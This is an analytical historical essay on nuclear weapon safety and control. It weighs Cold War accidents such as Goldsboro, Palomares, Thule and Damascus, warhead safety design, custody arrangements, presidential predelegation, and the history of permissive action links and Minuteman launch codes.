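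Even so, the finding weakens the case for counting those individuals as part of the system. If good judgement means trained judgement, the authors write, "it is not good judgment that prevented nuclear use". They credit "prudent judgment", which includes recognising what one does not know and sometimes means disobeying orders. They suggest training officers to listen to their own intuition. A military probably could not do much of this without weakening positive control, and an officer with different intuitions might trust a false alarm that the procedures would have caught.

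The study also concludes that the probability of inadvertent use was higher than people had expected. But its thirteen cases cannot establish a probability, because they were chosen for looking dangerous and nobody knows how many cases there were in all. The study acknowledges that its list might be complete or might be only a small part of the total. A follow-up by Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022), *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, acknowledges much debate over which episodes were close calls at all. For example, the historian Simon Miles has called Able Archer "the war scare that wasn't".

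### Postures that favour launching

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that the danger came more from the alert posture itself than from individual errors. A leader deciding whether to launch on warning would get a short briefing and choose from options drawn up long before, and officers would then carry out launch steps they had rehearsed many times. Anyone who wanted to question the warning would have only a few minutes to do so.

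In Perrow's terms, launch on warning is a deliberate choice of tight coupling, because it imposes a fixed sequence with no room for delay. But a leader can still decline to fire, and Blair's argument depends on how strongly the procedure would pressure them to launch. The record provides little evidence of how a leader would respond when told that missiles are on the way. According to Lewis and colleagues, neither the American president in 1979 nor the Soviet leader in 1983 knew about the false alarm while it was happening. In these cases, officers resolved the warning or declined to pass it on.

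### Repair or reduction

Critics who consider control inadequate disagree about whether anyone can fix it. Some favour reforms such as longer decision times, better locks and fail-safe reviews, which are independent examinations of how nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. In *On the Brink*, a review of the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, Sagan argues that no policy goal requires more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger. The Quincy Institute's *Achieving a Safer U.S. Nuclear Posture* proposes taking missiles off high alert, requiring a second senior official to authorise a launch, and cutting deployed strategic warheads by a third, to about 1,000. The institute expects these changes to reduce risk while preserving deterrence.

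Sagan's argument from normal accident theory is a reason to prefer repairs that reduce time pressure over those that add equipment. Taking missiles off alert loosens the coupling and gives people time to find a mistake. A new lock or sensor adds a part and perhaps another hidden connection, though a lock may still be worth the added complexity.

Other critics think the limits of control are inherent, so the only adequate remedy is to have far fewer weapons, or none. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concludes that better management might reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it, because of competing organisational agendas, bias, human frailty and failures that even a system's designers cannot understand. In *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, on OUPblog, Pelopidas and Egeland call the diplomacy of nuclear risk reduction a "false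 promise" for those seeking a durable solution, although they do not object to particular measures. Perrow thought that societies should abandon, sharply cut back or completely redesign some technologies with great catastrophic potential.

The case for inherent limits on control requires a minimum yearly risk of unintended nuclear war that repairs cannot reduce and that is high enough to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and repairs halve it every decade. The risk never reaches zero, but the chance that such a war ever happens is only about 18 per cent, however long the weapons exist. If repairs can never push the yearly risk below 0.1 per cent, the chance of war rises to about 68 per cent over a thousand years and keeps rising towards certainty. Perrow and Sagan give reasons to expect a minimum, but neither says how high it is.

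Cutting arsenals would reduce some dangers more than others. Halving an arsenal roughly halves the opportunities for a warhead to burn or fall from an aircraft. It does much less to reduce the danger of false warnings, because a leader with a hundred missiles can believe a faulty sensor as easily as one with a thousand. A war started by a false warning would probably kill fewer people if arsenals were smaller, but a leader with a small arsenal in fixed silos might be tempted to fire sooner. Abolition would remove the risk of accidental use for as long as it lasted. Defenders of deterrence would reply that it might also bring back large conventional wars, so the choice depends on more than how well the weapons are controlled.

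People who think control is adequate disagree with those who think it is inadequate on several questions. Did design or circumstances prevent a nuclear explosion when warheads burned or fell? Could a thief or a disloyal crew get past the locks and guards? Would officers and leaders with only minutes to decide doubt a convincing false warning often enough? How much can we infer about the next eighty years from some eighty years without an accidental nuclear detonation? Will automation remove human error, or will it add connections that nobody understands?

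## Accidents and weapon safety design

During the Cold War, crashes, fires and falls damaged dozens of American nuclear weapons. Some burned, and in others the conventional explosive blew up, but none produced a nuclear yield (energy from fission or fusion). Today's warheads have protections that the weapons in those accidents mostly lacked, so how close the old weapons came to a nuclear explosion is a separate question from how safe current ones are.

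### Sealed weapons

As a simple safeguard, crews kept the nuclear material in early atomic bombs apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. A crash could then set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. This mattered because accidents were common. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, counts more than 30 accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960. Sandia works on the firing and safety systems of American nuclear weapons.

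In the late 1950s designers began to seal the nuclear material permanently inside the weapon. A sealed weapon could be used at once, but only switches and similar devices kept it from exploding. Military leaders were confident in these devices. In a 1958 briefing documented in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), an officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero". Sandia's specialists were less sure, writing in 1959 that safety for weapons kept ready to fire was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

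An accident could produce a nuclear yield in two ways. A crash or fire might set off the conventional explosive around the nuclear material. A weapon is one-point safe if an explosion that starts at a single point, as it probably would in a crash, produces almost no nuclear yield. Alternatively, an electrical fault might trigger the firing system, which would detonate the explosive as designed, and one-point safety would not help. The danger in the 1961 Goldsboro accident was electrical. The historian Wellerstein (2013) notes in *The final switch* that people often dismiss that accident because a nuclear weapon is hard to set off by a knock.

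### Goldsboro, 1961

In the 1960s the US Strategic Air Command kept some B-52 bombers in the air around the clock with nuclear bombs aboard, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs lost a wing and broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

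One bomb went through nearly all of its normal arming sequence. Safing pins kept its internal power source off, and in wartime the crew would have pulled them out with a cord from the cockpit. The twisting of the aircraft as it broke up pulled them out, and the bomb's power came on as it fell clear. Pressure switches and a timer, meant to confirm that the bomb was dropping towards a target, operated normally because the bomb was falling. The parachute opened, the batteries started, and on impact the bomb generated its firing signal. A ready/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and blocked the signal.

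The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped earlier, and the bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The shock turned the indicator on its ready/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the weapon to detonate. This bomb was not close to a nuclear explosion, but it showed that an impact could move the same kind of switch that had stopped the first bomb. A 1987 Sandia review reported that the second bomb's conventional explosive went off, but Weaver writes that it did not. Searchers never recovered one part, which contained highly enriched uranium, and the government obtained the legal right to stop anyone from digging there.

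Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969 and counted four safety mechanisms on the first bomb. One had no effect once the bomb was in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two others. That left a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the United States and "a major catastrophe". Jones knew that crews had flown with this kind of switch wrongly enabled by a short circuit or human error. An internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes mentions "30-some incidents" in which the switch had operated inadvertently. Jones's memo also calls the bomb's safety inadequate for airborne alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

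Maggelet (2014) dissents most sharply, in *Anti-Nuclear Hysteria Versus the Historical Facts*. A retired Air Force nuclear weapons team chief, he is openly hostile to anti-nuclear writers but knows the hardware and the accident reports. He argues that each bomb had two electrically operated safety switches, that investigators found both set to safe in both bombs, and that no signal could therefore have reached the firing unit. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* partly supports this. Hansen agrees that three of the four arming devices on one bomb had operated, but adds that a second safing switch had not, and that the firing unit was uncharged. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, by contrast, counts six safety devices, five of which failed.

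Fuller versions of Sandia's 1961 reports came out in 2021. The National Security Archive (2022) reads them as confirming Jones's main point, that the first bomb behaved normally except for the switch set to "safe". The second switch Maggelet describes would make the escape less narrow, but perhaps not by much. By his own account, both switches needed aircraft power and crew action, so a wiring fault that moved one might also have moved the other. He replies that the fault would have had to put a specific voltage on specific pins. The crash did not settle this, because no such fault occurred.

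A designed safeguard stopped the bomb at Goldsboro, so the outcome was not pure luck. But it was lucky that the switch worked that day, because the same kind of switch had failed on other weapons.

### Palomares, 1966, and Thule, 1968

In January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares. Both aircraft crashed, killing seven crew members. The bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell separately. The conventional explosive in two of them (three, according to the National Security Archive) detonated on impact and scattered plutonium. Searchers found another bomb on land and recovered the last from the Mediterranean in April. For weeks, press officers could not confirm that a bomb was missing. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

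Two years later a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed on sea ice about seven miles from Thule Air Base in Greenland. One crew member died and the others ejected safely. The conventional explosive in all four bombs went off, according to Maggelet, and the crash spread radioactive debris over the ice. Crews removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and wreckage. The United States ended airborne alert the next day.

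One-point safety worked at both Palomares and Thule, where, by Maggelet's count, the explosive in a total of six bombs went off without any nuclear yield. But nothing contained the plutonium once the explosive had gone off, as Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned in 1958, when sealed weapons were new.

Six explosions without a nuclear yield are encouraging but do not prove much by themselves. If each had carried a 39 per cent chance of a nuclear yield, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Confidence in one-point safety therefore has to come mainly from tests and analysis. In tests of an early version of the warhead used in the Thule bombs, engineers had found a very slight nuclear release and modified the design.

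One-point safety also concerns a single weapon, but bombers carried several. In 1960 and 1975, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, asked whether an accident to one weapon could set off others nearby, a problem they called POPCORN. They wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975 that "there may be a problem".

Sagan was concerned that a crash on the early-warning radar at Thule could have looked like an attack, regardless of the bombs' design. Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 flying near the radar at all times so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it. This had already proved useful in November 1961, when headquarters lost contact with the radar because of a telephone fault. Headquarters prepared its alert bombers for take-off, then stood them down after the B-52 over Thule contacted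 the station.

The arrangement worked only if the bomber and the radar did not fail together, and a crash on the station would have knocked out both at once. Sandia's specialists had warned in 1959 that someone might mistake an accident for the start of a nuclear war. Accounts differ on what kept the aircraft clear of the radar. Schlosser credited the pilot with steering away from the base. Maggelet says the crew deliberately flew over the base to bail out, and the empty aircraft then flew on until it crashed. If Maggelet is right, how far from the radar it crashed depended a good deal on chance.

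### The 1968 criteria

Officials had been trying for a decade to decide how much risk was acceptable. A Pentagon study in the late 1950s assumed that Americans would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed a maximum probability of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for the less powerful atomic bombs. A second study estimated that, with weapons loaded on aircraft, the chance of an accidental explosion each decade was one in five for hydrogen bombs and 100 per cent for atomic bombs, though the last figure was evidently too high, since no accidental nuclear explosion occurred.

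By the late 1960s, agencies were quoting risk figures that they could not compare, because the figures differed in whether they covered one weapon or the whole arsenal, and a year or a lifetime. Some analysts also multiplied their figures by the small chance that an accident would happen at all, which made a fragile weapon look safe.

In a 1968 letter, Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set the limits that the United States still uses for the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. They are one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the letter to March 14, less than two months after the Thule crash. The accident limit assumes that an accident has already happened, so making accidents rarer does not help meet it. Both limits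 apply only before the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. Walske also required one-point safety. In the Department of Defense's current wording, if the explosive goes off at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

The first Goldsboro bomb almost certainly failed to meet the accident limit by a wide margin. If Jones was right that one switch remained, the bomb would have met the limit only if that switch was wrongly enabled at most once in a million times. At that rate, the thirty-odd known failures would imply about 30 million opportunities for failure, which seems far too many for an arsenal of tens of thousands of weapons. A second switch would greatly improve these odds, but only if it was independent of the first.

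### Designing for failure

There had been too few accidents to check the new limits by counting them, and engineers could not list everything that might happen to a weapon in a crash. A new safety group at Sandia burned and crushed components to see how they behaved, and the results shocked its engineers. Circuit boards melted and made unintended connections. Impacts forced switches closed, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The group mounted some of the ruined parts on a "burned board" to show managers and visiting officials.

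Its answer was to design weapons whose parts would fail in a predictable order. The approach, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, first isolates the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity, whether from lightning or a wrecked aircraft. The barrier has gateways, called strong links, to let a genuine signal through. Each opens only to a complex pattern of pulses that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate, and a wrong pattern locks it shut. A person has to supply the pattern for at least one gateway, because the weapon does not store it.

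No barrier survives every fire, so the weapon also contains weak links, which are parts it needs to detonate, chosen because they fail at lower temperatures than the barrier and the strong links. A fire hot enough to break through the barrier should already have disabled the weapon. The Goldsboro bomb, an older design, was safe only as long as a switch stayed in the right position.

Engineers can claim a one-in-a-million risk without running a million tests by multiplying the failure rates of separate safety subsystems. This method is valid only if the subsystems fail independently, and Weaver concedes that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs, as normal accident theory also holds. The accuracy of the official figures therefore depends on how well engineers understand what a single crash or fire could do to several parts at once.

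Two other features mainly guard against another accident like Palomares. Insensitive high explosive resists shock and heat so well that the chance of setting it off by accident is negligible. A fire-resistant pit, a casing around the nuclear core, holds molten plutonium long enough for firefighters to put out a fire. But insensitive explosive is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, so designers have left it out of some weapons to meet military requirements. The Department of Defense acknowledges that not every warhead type has every safety feature, but maintains that every type meets the numerical criteria.

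### Damascus, 1980

The new design reached the stockpile slowly. In 1974 Sandia told the government that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed repair or retirement. Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for some 30 years, called the response "mostly delaying actions", and defense officials reacted angrily to the burned board. A formal review then found that nobody could calculate how unsafe the existing weapons were in some accidents. Sandia named four weapons that urgently needed attention, including the B28, the type of bomb involved in the Thule crash, and the B53, a bomb closely related to the Titan II missile's warhead. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but all four weapons were still a concern in 1987.

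In September 1980 a repairman in a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell about 70 feet, bounced and hit the missile, which began to leak fuel from a pressurised tank. About eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded. The blast killed one person, seriously injured others and threw the warhead out of the silo. According to Maggelet, the warhead landed in a ditch about 500 feet away.

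Every safeguard meant to keep a maintenance mistake from destroying the missile failed, but the warhead's safeguards worked. Its conventional explosive did not go off, and no radioactive material escaped. Schlosser has said the accident could have destroyed Arkansas. Maggelet argues that a nuclear explosion was impossible because the warhead could not receive power until it had sensed the forces of both launch and re-entry, and because the blast had separated it from the section of the missile that contained its batteries.

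On the facts he gives, Maggelet has the stronger argument, though the two reasons deserve different weight. Designers had planned for the warhead to require the forces of a real flight, but the explosion tore it away from its batteries by chance. Weaver also cautions that accidents can imitate the conditions that such sensors detect, as the fall at Goldsboro did. Damascus is therefore good evidence that the warhead's safeguards worked in that explosion, but weaker evidence that they would have worked in one that left the warhead attached.

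### The Drell panel

By 1990, only about half of the weapons in the US stockpile had the new design, which Sandia's engineers had first recommended more than twenty years earlier. The short-range attack missile, a nuclear missile that B-52s carried on alert at their bases, was a particular worry. Senior officials avoided questions about its warhead for years, according to Stevens. They stopped only after the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress and the Washington Post exposed the issue. By the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

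That year a committee of the House of Representatives asked a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell to examine the whole stockpile. *Nuclear weapon safety*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists summarising the panel's findings, reports that most weapons would have to be either retired or modified to meet the modern criteria, and that for some weapons the data for a credible safety analysis did not exist. The panel recommended fitting every weapon in the stockpile with Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

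The end of the Cold War contributed a lot to what followed. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and moved their weapons into storage, which ended the situation that Cheney's ban had addressed. The government also retired many older weapons. In 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged that retirements had done much to resolve the panel's concerns. The group, which campaigns for disarmament, thought that the weapons the United States then planned to keep were fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion, but it still saw some risk that a fire or explosion would scatter plutonium.

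Specialists seem to have remained fairly confident. At a 2012 workshop held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists, participants generally worried more about cost, security, and command and control than about warhead safety. One said safety "is not something I lose sleep over". Weaver broadly agreed in 2014 but had two reservations. Engineers in the 1950s and 1960s had also believed their designs were safe, until accidents and tests showed otherwise. And when Sandia resumed major warhead work in the 2000s after a long gap, new engineers had to rediscover why their predecessors had made particular choices.

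### How many accidents

The Pentagon's official list contains 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, which the military calls "Broken Arrows". Maggelet notes that the list grew from 17 entries in 1968 to 27 in 1977.

In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser calls the figure of 32 arbitrary. He obtained a declassified military document listing about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967 alone. Many were trivial, but two of Sandia's leading safety engineers, Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, had never seen the document and had not heard of many of the events in it.

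The official list is also an unreliable guide to which accidents were dangerous. According to Schlosser, 16 of the 32 accidents on it could not have caused a nuclear explosion, some because the bomb contained no nuclear material. The list omits a fire at Lakenheath air base in England in January 1961, when a fighter dropped its fuel tanks on the runway and burning fuel engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the plane. Firefighters put the fire out before the bomb's explosive could detonate. Schlosser says the American and British governments both denied that the fire happened.

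Maggelet and his co-author James Oskins count about 66 American accidents, about double the official total. They use a 1957 Pentagon definition that includes major mechanical damage, and their additions include bombs that aircraft dropped by mistake and lightning strikes on missiles. Maggelet is a critic of the anti-nuclear movement and dismisses Schlosser's "hundreds" of accidents, so his higher total suggests the official count is probably too low. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* identifies just thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation, but its definition covers false alarms and loss of command as well as accidents to weapons.

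None of these totals measures how close any weapon came to exploding. They can include a bomb that fell into the sea without its nuclear core, but may omit a faulty switch that somebody reset. Safety engineers also need to know about small faults, because a history of them made the last switch at Goldsboro untrustworthy.

### Minot and later incidents

The Pentagon's list has no accidents after 1980, but weapons have been in danger since then. In May 2008 a maintenance crew went to check a faulty sensor in a Minuteman missile silo in Wyoming and found that a fire had burned there unnoticed five days earlier. A battery charger had leaked hydrogen, air had not been circulating, a flammable shotgun case was nearby, and the missile's cables had a lot of duct tape on them. The fire destroyed cables leading to the missile but did not damage the warhead.

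In August 2007, a bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed missiles from Minot, North Dakota, to Louisiana. This was a failure of handling and did not test the warheads' internal safeguards. The loaded bomber stood unguarded overnight before the flight and for another nine hours after landing, until a maintenance crew in Louisiana recognised the weapons. Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command, said he knew of no more disturbing incident since he began working with nuclear weapons in 1966. There had been warnings in 2003, when half of the air force units responsible for nuclear weapons failed their safety and security inspections, even though they knew the inspectors were coming.

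Minot also shows a gap in the numerical limits. The warhead standard covers the chance that a weapon would explode in an accident, but not how often accidents happen or how well people respond, which depend on handling. If the bomber had crashed on the way, the rescuers would not have known there was plutonium in the wreckage. Afterwards the air force changed its handling rules and began putting placards on nuclear weapons in storage, according to Chatham House.

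In the best-known recent mishap, on March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a supersonic missile without a nuclear warhead into Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state. The National Security Archive cites it as an example of how such an accident could start a wider conflict. Accidents involving nuclear weapons themselves can take much longer to become public. The fullest official accounts of Goldsboro appeared sixty years after the crash, so a lack of reported accidents in the 2020s would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

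### Other countries' weapons

Almost all of this evidence is American. Chatham House reports that little is known about past accidents in most nuclear-armed states, and that governments often play down the accidents they do disclose. Maggelet and Oskins count no accidents involving British weapons and six in the Soviet Union, four of them on submarines. The low Soviet figure probably reflects secrecy more than safety. Schlosser suggests using a country's rate of industrial accidents as a rough guide to how well it manages nuclear weapons. That method would imply well over six Soviet accidents, but nobody can check the estimate. In 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear weapons, collided in the Atlantic.

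A warhead that Pakistan or India keeps in a bunker is safer than the weapons at Damascus and Thule were, because it is not exposed to rocket fuel or aircraft crashes. But storing a warhead apart from its missile does not give it the simple protection of the early American bombs, whose nuclear material was kept outside the weapon.

The United States could share some of its safety designs, as studies by Sandia and a NATO workshop recommended in the mid-1990s. They favoured informal exchanges among the five nuclear powers recognised at the time, and Weaver would consider extending these to India and Pakistan. The studies also identified a risk that a government with safer warheads may feel able to keep more of them assembled and ready to fire. The safer design would reduce the danger from a crash, but keeping more warheads ready would leave less time to catch a mistaken order.

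## Locks, custody and unauthorised use

The safety devices in a warhead protect it against crashes and fires, but they do little to stop someone who knows how to fire it properly. To use a weapon, a thief, a rebellious officer or a crew acting alone would need physical possession of it and everything required to arm it, and some crews had both for much of the Cold War.

### Custody before locks

The first American atomic bombs had no locks, so the government relied on keeping them away from soldiers, in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, the defense secretary raised the question of military custody with President Truman. Truman refused to hand the bombs over. Knight-Boyle quotes him explaining that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

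Civilian custody provided strong negative control but poor positive control, because a bomb in a commission storehouse would be little use against a surprise attack. Over the next two decades the weapons passed to the armed forces in stages. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) dates the final transfer to 1966–67. By then the United States had sent thousands of weapons to Europe, many of them for allied forces to fire. American law required the United States to keep possession of these until the president released them.

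In late 1960 Representative Chet Holifield and four colleagues visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to see how custody worked. The Joint Committee (1961) warned President Kennedy that a "fictional" system of custody risked unauthorised use. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, later recalled fighter-bombers with German markings standing ready with American nuclear bombs aboard, guarded by one young American sentry with a rifle.

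The April survey *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962) also found that, at some allied air bases, the American custodians were responsible for accounting for the weapons but did not control who entered the fenced areas where the armed aircraft stood. Allied troops worked so closely with the weapons that they were helping to enforce the two-person rule on the Americans.

Officials disagreed about how bad this was. A task force under General Earle Partridge judged the safeguards on weapons under US control adequate but recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing those assigned to allied forces, according to a National Security Archive briefing reproduced by OpEdNews. The National Security Archive also reports that Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law". There is no public evidence that any ally tried to take a weapon. But at bases like these, the security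 of the weapons depended on the loyalty of allied troops, because the Americans at the fence could probably not have stopped them.

### Eisenhower's advance permission

Some American commanders could also have started a nuclear war with permission they already held. In April 1956 President Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. Warning of an attack was poor, and the government had no quick way to send a nuclear order. That February, according to Knight-Boyle, Eisenhower had suggested to his advisers that a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would use every weapon at hand.

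In late 1959 Eisenhower approved wider instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands. They could use nuclear weapons if a major attack left no time for the president to decide, or if they could not reach him. This authority lasted only until contact was possible again. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) points out that for American forces overseas the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. If Soviet and allied armies had suddenly overwhelmed US troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

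Eisenhower told officials in 1958 that delegating nuclear authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. He also tightened the draft instructions so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". These careful formal controls still left a commander to judge alone, under attack, whether the president was really out of reach.

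Within days of taking office in January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the president that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy still left the predelegation instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, voiced concern that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and argued that only the president should decide on a response. The following year he nevertheless recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions.

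By 1964 the instructions had a code name, "Furtherance". According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), they required commanders to carry out a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied regardless of which country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or an accident. The strike was "automatic" only in that the orders left commanders little choice; no machine would have launched it.

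On October 14, 1968, Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous". Johnson approved the new ones the next day. Commanders could now make a limited response against the country responsible, and had to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces. Nobody has explained publicly why the change took until the last months of Johnson's presidency. Until then, a commander who destroyed Chinese cities after an accidental Soviet attack would have been following orders, so a lock would not have helped.

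Secrecy made such mistakes harder to find. Burr notes that even people writing top-secret studies of the weaknesses in nuclear command could not freely discuss predelegation. The first published reference to it seems to date from 1983, and the main documents came out between 1998 and 2012.

### What the locks were for

Two-person rules and coded locks deal with different threats. A two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone is near a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each can spot and stop a wrong act by the other. It guards against one disturbed or careless person, but does much less against two people who collude, or a whole unit that acts on its own or changes sides.

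A permissive action link can stop a whole unit from using a weapon without authorisation, because the unit does not have the code to unlock it. Feaver told the Senate that in the later Cold War these locks protected weapons in remote places near potential battlefields. Agnew brought the idea to Congress. Holifield recalled him suggesting an electronic device, with Americans holding the master control, to protect against seizure or a "Colonel's Revolt".

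Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allied forces until there was a plan to lock them. On June 6, 1962 he ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands in Europe, whether American or allied forces would fire it. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a memo from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, listing four possible aims for a lock:

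- to stop a psychotic individual
- to meet the legal and political requirement of American control
- to stop American or allied troops from firing without authority in a crisis or in battle
- to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards met part of the first aim and that the available locks would "certainly deter" troops from firing without authority. He did not think current technology could guarantee that a seized weapon would stay useless. He told Kennedy that a rushed programme was technically possible at relatively small cost, so ordering one was a policy decision. Whatever Kennedy decided, Wiesner recommended developing a better lock that designers could build into all future weapons.

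The memo also shows that control of a locked weapon depends on who has the code. Any level of command could hold it, from a distant headquarters to the American officer guarding the weapon. Wiesner wrote that if the guard had the code, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was without the lock, and about as easy for American troops to misuse. Governments rarely disclose who has the code, so outsiders can learn little about actual control from knowing that a weapon has a lock.

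### Why the military resisted

The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, explained why at a closed hearing in September 1962, according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. He accepted that the links were useful where foreign troops might get hold of a weapon. But he expected communications in a nuclear war to be "tenuous", and feared that American units would be "disarmed in effect" if an explosion destroyed the headquarters with the codes they needed to fire their weapons.

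In 1962 it was reasonable to worry that locks could prevent retaliation. Holifield told Lemnitzer that one base his committee visited relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. If that base's weapons had been locked, a cut cable could have left it unable to retaliate. Lemnitzer replied that better communications were on the way. A lock reduces readiness only slightly if the code can reliably get through, so it made sense to introduce the locks and the new communications together.

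Some of the resistance came from Congress. Holifield had done as much as anyone to start the programme, but he and some colleagues objected when it grew to cover weapons held by American forces, including those on ships, where they saw no danger of seizure and some risk of delay. They had thought of the lock mainly as protection against foreigners. But members of Congress also worried about some American units. According to another part of the briefing reproduced by OpEdNews, committee members recommended in the same period that weapons be moved back from the front line so that commanders about to be overrun would not decide on their own to fire them.

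### How long the locks took

The Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the locks for Europe would cost about $23 million and be in place by August 1964, and Wiesner passed this estimate on to Kennedy. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the programme received the highest national priority in March 1963. But Kennedy's order did not cover the long-range missiles in the United States or at sea. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials postponed any decision on the land-based missiles until they had a feasibility study.

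The next part of Minuteman's history is disputed. Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that McNamara told him that in the 1960s he had thought the locks on these missiles were real. Blair, who had served in a Minuteman launch crew, said that until 1977 the unlocking code was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. On his account, Strategic Air Command worried more about a delayed launch than about an unauthorised one.

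The Air Force told the House Armed Services Committee in January 2014, in response to a question, that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

Blair (2015) responded with documents, including a 1973 technical manual that has the code switches set to eight zeros "under normal conditions". The manual alone would not refute the Air Force, since crews might have changed the setting before a launch, but Blair reports that the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 is stronger evidence. It describes a project to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them and sending it with the launch order instead.

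The command's history does not give the digits, so the evidence that the code was all zeros comes from the manual, the checklist and the memories of Blair and other former crew members. The digits matter less than where the code was kept, because if crews already had it, the lock did not let anyone outside the launch centre block a launch. The Air Force's denial does not address this, and Blair's argument is the stronger one.

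The 1977 change followed from a plan to save money. The Air Force wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it planned to let one officer sleep during a shift. Because this weakened the two-person rule, it moved the code elsewhere to compensate. Blair says crews had already been sleeping on duty for years in breach of the rule. If so, for part of many shifts the safeguard was one awake officer and a code that both officers knew, rather than the two watchful officers the rule required.

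### The fail-safe review

Missile submarines were the last to get coded control. The Navy had long argued that submarines might be out of contact when an order came, and that a rogue captain could not launch alone because a launch required so many of the crew. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked a panel led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, for a fail-safe review of the American arsenal. The panel reported in 1992. Most of its findings remain secret, but coded control of submarine missiles followed and was completed in 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's order for Europe.

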